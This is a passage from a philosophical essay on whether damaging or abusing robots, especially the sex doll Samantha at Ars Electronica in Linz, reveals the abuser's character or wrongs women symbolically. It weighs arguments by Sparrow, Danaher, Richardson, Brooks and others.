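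MacIntyre's concept of a practice seems a poor fit for some of this, because his practices aim at excellence, and it is hard to say what excellence prostitution or an oppressive marriage would aim at. Coeckelbergh uses the word for any shared way of behaving. But his approach usefully raises the question of what practice the visitors in Linz were taking part in. The most obvious answer is an interactive exhibition whose organisers told people that the doll liked to be touched. If visitors became rough there, the people who designed the situation would deserve a fair share of the criticism, which agrees with Coeckelbergh's view that vice is also a failure of the social environment. Connecting the damage with prostitution instead would require knowing something about the people who caused it.

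Sparrow's three examples differ greatly in how well they are documented. Anyone can check what happened to Spot, because Boston Dynamics published the footage. Sparrow counts two heavy kicks in it and says it has about 20 million views. The man was kicking Spot to test it, which counts against seeing the kicks as a sign of vice. Cappuccio and colleagues excuse a worker who does much the same thing.

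*Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality* (Strait, Contreras and Duarte Vela, 2018) cites a 2015 study of children's abuse of social robots, by Brščić and colleagues, for an 8% rate of explicit physical abuse. This is the strongest example of abuse among the three cases, but it involves children, whose characters are still forming.

Samantha is the weakest case. Coeckelbergh repeats Santos's word "barbarians" and refers to "molesters", though no witness has described any. He was at the festival, but he reports nothing about the doll that he saw for himself. The programme, Ars Electronica's *AI—The other I Symposium* (2017), lists him on the opening panel, "How Cultures Shape Technology", and as the speaker of "Romantic Cyborgs".

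### How much one act can reveal

Even a well-documented act might reveal little about a person's character. *Designing Virtuous Sex Robots* (Peeters and Haselager, 2019) follows Aristotle in describing virtues as stable dispositions to act well, and vices are presumably stable too. A single broken finger does not show a stable disposition, and it looks the same whether the visitor was cruel, curious or clumsy.

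Some philosophers doubt that stable character traits exist at all. Cappuccio and colleagues discuss Gilbert Harman, who argued from psychological experiments that situations explain conduct better than character does. They reply that character may be fragmented and still exist, and that experiments which record only behaviour don't capture Aristotle's distinction between a vicious person, who does wrong willingly, and a weak-willed one, who does it against his own better judgement. This is a reasonable defence of virtue ethics, but it makes an unknown visitor's character harder to judge, because an observer would need to know his state of mind as well as what he did.

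Strait and colleagues provide some evidence about whether abusing a robot reveals anything about a person's character. They collected messages that Twitter users had sent to Bina48 and Sophia, two humanoid robots with their own accounts. For each robot, they picked ten users who had sent it something abusive and ten who had not. They counted sexual, racist, violent and generally insulting remarks as abusive, including calling the robot stupid. They then gathered 50 other tweets by each of the 40 users, 25 from before the message to the robot and 25 from after it, and counted how many were abusive.

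Users who had abused a robot were abusive in 15% of their other tweets, compared with 3% for users who had not. The difference is large for a study of this kind and unlikely to be due to chance, but the abusive users varied a good deal, so some may have been fairly civil in their other tweets.

A correlation like this supports the claim that abusing a robot reveals a person's character. If people who insult robots also tend to insult people, then an insult to a robot is some evidence of what a person is like. The correlation doesn't establish that the abuse shapes character, because the same figures would appear if people who were already hostile abused both robots and people. Comparing the 25 earlier tweets with the 25 later ones might have given a hint of whether abusing the robot made people worse, but Strait and colleagues report only the combined rate.

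The study offers only limited support for the idea that abusing a robot reveals a person's character. As the researchers point out, all the tweets came from around the same time, so the abusers may have had an antisocial personality or may just have been going through a bad spell, which is not a character flaw. Typing an insult to a robot's public account, where other people can read it, also differs from handling a doll in an exhibition. If somebody was deliberately rough with Samantha, the study gives a modest reason to suspect that he was unpleasant in other ways, but it gives no reason to think that the roughness was deliberate.

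### A sex robot that can refuse

Peeters and Haselager, using the virtue approach, reason that if robots can encourage vices, they can probably encourage virtues too, a point on which they disagree with Sparrow. They propose giving a sex robot a "consent-module". The robot and its user would have to communicate about what was going to happen, and the robot would sometimes decline and end the encounter. The module is meant to keep the user from getting used to instant satisfaction and to train compassion, which they define as caring for another person without losing sight of one's own needs.

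Trials of the robot would start with patients who have narcissistic personality disorder, whose symptoms include a lack of empathy and a tendency to exploit others. The patients would already be in therapy, and psychiatrists, psychologists and sexologists would supervise. The robot might learn its responses from recordings of compassionate people reacting to different kinds of behaviour.

Peeters and Haselager acknowledge several problems. A user could ignore the robot's refusal and act out a rape more realistically than he could with a robot that never objects. They say the robot might shut down completely, but they have no solution, and this is a main reason they want supervised tests first. Narcissistic patients might also learn to manipulate people more skilfully. And if a robot can overrule its owner, someone has to decide when it may do so and who is responsible for the consequences.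 They compare this to a robot that fetches beer and must stop when its owner has had enough, except that drunkenness is much easier to measure than a failing of character.

Peeters and Haselager present their proposal as something to investigate. It depends entirely on the claim that how people treat robots helps form their character, for which there is still no direct evidence. Samantha had no such feature if Santos was right that there was no "dummy mode".

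## Does damaging a robot shaped like a woman wrong women?

Kant's argument and virtue ethics both locate the wrong of robot abuse in the abuser. Some people who objected to the damage in Linz were concerned about women, whose bodies the doll imitated. Their complaint is about symbolic harm, a wrong done to a group through what an act or object expresses about them.

Damaging a woman-shaped robot might wrong women in two ways. The expressive claim is that the act shows contempt for women and wrongs them for that reason alone. The causal claim is that it spreads contempt, so that people end up treating women worse. Supporting the causal claim requires evidence about effects, while the expressive claim depends on what the act meant. If a man paints a racist caricature on a wall at night and rain washes it off before anyone sees it, he has changed nobody's attitudes, but many people would still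 say that he insulted the group he drew.

### Norris and Brooks on Samantha

Norris published her article in the New Statesman on 28 September 2017, as the news was breaking. She accepted the unsupported report that a group of men had attacked the doll, and saw the attack as the kind of violence that follows when men learn that they may do anything to an object resembling a woman's body. She expected some readers to reply that the incident proved the need for sex robots as an outlet for male aggression. She answered that no evidence supports this, partly because the robots are too new to study. She also argued that sex robots make male violence seem normal, because they cannot refuse and so teach men to associate pleasure with a lack of consent.

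If the robots were too new for research to show that they reduce violence, it could not show that they normalise it either. Norris's example of a robot designed to make non-consent erotic is also disputed. She said that "Frigid Farrah", a setting on a robot from a different company, True Companion, encourages owners to simulate rape. Her September article leaves out the company's reply that this was "pure conjecture", which she had included two months earlier in *A rape-able sex robot makes the world more dangerous for women* (2017). But the company's own website said that the robot would not appreciate an advance in this mode, so her reading had some basis.

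Victoria Brooks, a lecturer in law at the University of Westminster, objected on the doll's behalf in an article for The Conversation. She argues that people do not agree on what sex is, and that its joys and sufferings differ from one body to another. Lawmakers, institutions and lovers often assume they know what somebody else wants, and she thinks this assumption is often the root of suffering. She draws on the philosopher Spinoza for an "embodied" ethic of judging an act by what a body experiences rather than by what others believe about it. By this test, she says, Samantha clearly "would not have wanted what she got".

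That last step is the weakest. A test based on a body's own experience gives no result for a body that has none. Saying what Samantha would have wanted also looks like the kind of assumption Brooks warns against. The makers and organisers claimed the opposite in their publicity, where Ars Electronica (2017) told visitors that the doll "wants to be touched and kissed", but that claim is no better as evidence.

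The New Statesman reprinted Brooks's piece under a headline about whether sex robots should have rights, but she does not call for a legal right to refuse sex. She says the law would have to recognise the robot as human, so she prefers an ethic that starts from the empathy people feel for Samantha. Her argument comes closer than any other in this debate to treating the doll as a moral patient. It would apply equally to a male doll, unlike Norris's complaint, which depends on the doll's resemblance to a woman.

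In *Is Sex With Robots Rape?*, Eskens gives a reason to treat these complaints separately. Consent is valid only if the person giving it is informed, acts voluntarily and can weigh the consequences. A robot that says yes or no meets none of these conditions, so its words have no moral force. Eskens argues that sex without consent wrongs an unconscious child but not a robot because the child has a moral status that the robot lacks. If that is right, consent matters in Samantha's case only because of what the lack of it might represent.

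### What sex with a robot represents

Sparrow (2017), in *Robots, rape, and representation*, gives the most detailed account of this. A journal accepted the paper in May 2017, four months before the festival, so he was not responding to Samantha. He starts from the premise that nobody can literally rape a robot, or even have sex with one, because sex is a relation between beings that can feel. But people can represent these acts. He imagines a robot, made to look like a real woman, that says no to a man, backs away and finally shouts that he is raping it. If the man carries on, the scene clearly represents rape, and the victim represented can only be a woman.

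Sparrow believes that enjoying such scenes may well lead to real rapes, because the scenes associate rape with pleasure, much as advertising associates a product with pleasure. But he doubts, both here and in his later paper on virtue, that this causal claim will persuade people who disagree about violent media. Some people even predict that robots would provide a harmless release. The claim may also apply too widely, because if simulated rape causes rape, then shooting a humanoid robot for the thrill of it should presumably cause murder.

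He therefore turns to the expressive claim. He argues that the "rape" of robots would endorse rape even if it never increased the number of real rapes, and that the man who performs it would be guilty of something like complicity.

Sparrow argues that what an act represents depends on what other members of the community would infer on seeing or hearing about it. On this view, a robot fetishist's act could still represent women even if he desires robots as robots and isn't thinking of women at all.

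Robots that cannot refuse, which seem to have included Samantha, are a harder case. If rape is sex without consent, and the robot never consents, a fully informed observer could conclude that all sex with it represents rape. Sparrow suspects that most people in Australia, North America and Britain would disagree, and he leaves the question open. He rejects the compromise that a robot's silence represents refusal only if the robot can say yes, because onlookers cannot tell what its software would allow it to say, and designers could escape criticism by leaving out the words for consent.

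A realistic female robot that can refuse sex allows its users to simulate rape. One that never refuses also demeans women, by falsely representing them as always available, an idea Sparrow considers central to "rape culture". Sparrow concludes that there may be no ethical way to build a sex robot modelled on a woman, although one that looked enough like a machine would avoid most of the problem.

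Sparrow concedes that, without the causal claim, the idea that it is wrong to *enjoy* these representations has to rely on virtue ethics. A man's treatment of a robot at home would then be bad mainly because of what it reveals about him. The claim that women are wronged is more convincing when applied to the robot's design. Building such a robot takes money, a team of engineers and sustained thought, so Sparrow thinks it expresses contempt much more strongly than using one.

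### Can the meaning change?

The philosopher John Danaher noticed that many objections to sex robots share a structure. Danaher (2017), in *The Symbolic-Consequences Argument in the Sex Robot Debate*, sets it out roughly as follows:

1. Sex robots represent, or will represent, ethically problematic sexual norms.
2. If so, developing or using them will have bad consequences.
3. So sex robots will have bad consequences, and we should probably do something about it.

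This makes the robots' meaning the first step in a causal argument. Danaher largely accepts the first premise for robots designed as ever-willing women. He once tentatively argued that there might be reason to outlaw some sex robots for their symbolism alone. By 2017 he thought that symbolism could not settle the matter, because it can be removed or reformed.

Danaher suggests that designers could remove the demeaning message by making robots that look more like ordinary women, sometimes refuse at random, and clearly signal consent when they do not refuse. But this proposal, like Peeters and Haselager's consent module, faces Sparrow's dilemma, because removing one demeaning message risks enabling a worse one.

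The symbolism can be changed because cultures attach different meanings to the same practice. Danaher reports that among the Merina of Madagascar, a husband is expected to pay his wife after sex as a sign of respect. The Fore of Papua New Guinea honoured their dead by eating them, but this spread a disease, which gave them a strong reason to show respect differently. Danaher argues that if sex robots turned out to do more good than harm, we might similarly have reason to change what they mean to us.

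This is a good argument against condemning sex robots permanently. It is a weaker answer to Norris, who was writing about what an act meant in 2017. A racial slur also gets its meaning from convention, and it still insults people. Danaher accepts that the current meaning of sex robots is problematic.

His doubts about the second premise are better supported. There were too few sex robots for anyone to have studied their effects, and thousands of studies of pornography have reached conflicting conclusions. Research on dolls has not settled the question either. *Design, Use, and Effects of Sex Dolls and Sex Robots*, a literature review, found that some authors predicted companionship and greater satisfaction, while others predicted that men would learn to disregard consent and that women and girls would feel inadequate. *Sex Doll Ownership* says that many claims of harm "make sense at face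 value" but rest on evidence that is open to challenge.

Danaher recommends treating sex robots as a social experiment by releasing them gradually, monitoring the results and being willing to stop if serious risks appear. This is a sensible response to the causal claim, but we could not learn from monitoring whether a robot insults women.

### Richardson's campaign and Devlin's reply

Kathleen Richardson, of De Montfort University in Leicester, called for a campaign against sex robots in 2015. In *The Asymmetrical ‘Relationship’*, she criticises the writer David Levy for using prostitution as a model for sex between people and robots. In prostitution, she argues, only the buyer's wishes count, and he treats the seller as a thing. One buyer she quotes compared prostitution to "renting a girlfriend or wife". She thinks robots based on this model will reinforce buyers' lack of empathy towards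 women.

Richardson also doubts that robots would reduce prostitution, as Levy hoped they would. She points out that dolls and vibrators are already available, yet the share of men who reported ever having paid for sex rose from 5.6% in 1990 to 8.8% in 2000. These substitutes did not prevent the increase, but it might have been larger without them.

A month after the news from Linz, an interviewer asked Kathleen Richardson whether it was not better for robots to serve this function than real women. She replied, "Is it better to have black robots to be racist against?" (Murray, 2017, *Professor Kathleen Richardson on ethical problems with sex robots*). This is a powerful version of the expressive claim, because most people would find such a product insulting without needing evidence of its effects. But it assumes that using a sex robot is as plainly contemptuous as racial abuse. Someone might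 buy a doll out of loneliness, which could hardly explain shouting racist insults at a machine. The comparison works better for a person who enjoys breaking a woman-shaped robot than for one who merely owns it.

Danaher, Brian Earp and Anders Sandberg reply that a general campaign against sex robots would be hard to justify without a very conservative sexual ethic, which the campaigners would probably reject. They also object that Richardson treats all sex work as exploitative, according to Inverse's *Anti-Sex Robot Activists Might Be Wrong About the Future*. Inverse adds that the campaign first sought an outright ban but later only asked academics to consider the issues.

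Richardson is concerned for women, but she does not support rights for robots. In *Sex Robot Matters* (2017), she argues that slavery and the case for machine rights both rest on the distorted idea that a human being can be property. She would therefore have little sympathy with Brooks's approach, although Brooks too thinks that people may not want to repeat some elements of relationships with sex workers.

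The computer scientist Kate Devlin shares some of Richardson's misgivings but would rather shape the technology while it is young than ban it. In Goldsmiths' *In defence of sex machines*, she agrees that men have designed these robots for men and that people should challenge the stereotypes. But she argues that a robot need not copy either sex, and that sex robots might be useful in therapy, perhaps even for sex offenders. She is mostly defending robots that people might build in future. Samantha, which Vitzthum describes as "aggressively blonde", is closer to the designs she wants to move away from.

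### What the damage in Linz could have meant

Sparrow, Danaher and Richardson mainly discuss sex with robots and the design of robots for sex. Their arguments would have to be extended to cover the damage in Linz, which consisted of broken fingers and other wear. Deliberately breaking the fingers of a doll that looks like a woman could represent violence against a woman, much as burning an effigy represents violence against the person it depicts. It would less obviously insult women in general, since breaking a male mannequin's fingers would not normally insult men. Norris could reply that the two cases differ because violence against women is a familiar social pattern and the doll was displayed as a sexual object.

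On Sparrow's account, a visitor's private opinion of women would not settle what his act meant, but observers would still need to know what he did. A visitor who squeezed Samantha's hand too hard, at an exhibit that invited touching, has not represented an assault, just as someone who trips and knocks over a war memorial has not insulted the dead. The expressive claim therefore requires a deliberate act, even if the visitor did not hate women, and nobody has documented such an act. Norris went further and wrote that the men, "consciously or not", were enacting a fantasy of domination, but she could not have known this because nobody had identified them.

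Newspapers may have shaped much of what the damage meant to the public. One of the two ways Sparrow suggests for deciding what an act represents is to ask what most people conclude when they learn about it. Almost everyone learned about Samantha from reports that used words such as "molested", as NZ Herald did, or described visitors "assaulting the robot", as Brown did. This approach has the odd result that clumsy handling could come to express contempt for women because of a journalist's choice of verb.

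The other approach is to ask what a fully informed person would conclude. The headlines would then not matter, but nobody fully knows what happened in that room. So the case that visitors insulted women either depends partly on the coverage or is unproven.

Even the coverage differed on what the incident meant. On the day Norris's article appeared, the same magazine ran the satirical list in which Bush wondered whether men had queued to grope the robot and what small talk they had made. He called the whole thing "essentially creepy" but treated it as a joke, while Norris saw it as violence against women.

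The evidence better supports an expressive complaint about the exhibit itself. The festival's surviving text describes a woman-shaped machine that responds to touching and kissing with growing arousal "until she even has an orgasm". It mentions no way for the doll to refuse, so the doll as described comes close to Sparrow's woman who is always available. Vitzthum points out that the erotic industry calls its androids "dolls", which suggests something harmless and easy to control, while nobody uses that word for military androids.

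An informed observer would also consider that art exhibitions often show things to question them, and that the festival's website listed a film about a male sex doll for women. But the website's text about Samantha contains no criticism of the doll.

### An insult in a church

The writer Laura Bates visited a brothel in Berlin that offered 15 sex dolls. According to New Statesman (2025), she found one with its clothes slashed and part of its genitals torn off. Like Santos, she saw the damage only afterwards.

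In *Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment*, Blair, Gregory and Foster (2025) report an incident that one of them witnessed. They placed a robot in a large working church in the United Kingdom for three days to survey visitors as they left and answer questions about the building's history. The robot was a head with a projected face and a voice designed to sound female. It ended the conversation if someone repeatedly strayed from the subject. When it did this to a group of visitors, one visitor called it "a whore".

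In one respect this is better evidence of symbolic harm than anything from Linz. "Whore" is an established insult to women, so its meaning does not depend on headlines or on guesses about a stranger's motives. Somebody directed it at a machine even in a church, where people usually behave respectfully.

The account does not show how common such incidents are, or that the female voice caused this one, since there was no male voice for comparison. It also relies on one researcher's field notes, because the team chose not to film visitors. *Robots Racialized in the Likeness of Marginalized Social Identities* (2018) describes aggression towards female-gendered robots as surprisingly frequent, which gives some reason to think the incident was not isolated.

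Nobody followed up with the visitor to find out whether the outburst affected how he or she treated women. Strait and colleagues warn only that sexualised abuse of a female robot "may reinforce" the abuser's stereotypes. Danaher suggests that sex robots should sometimes refuse, but the visitor insulted this robot just after it had ended the conversation, so a refusal might provoke the contempt it is meant to discourage. We can't tell from one remark how often that would happen.
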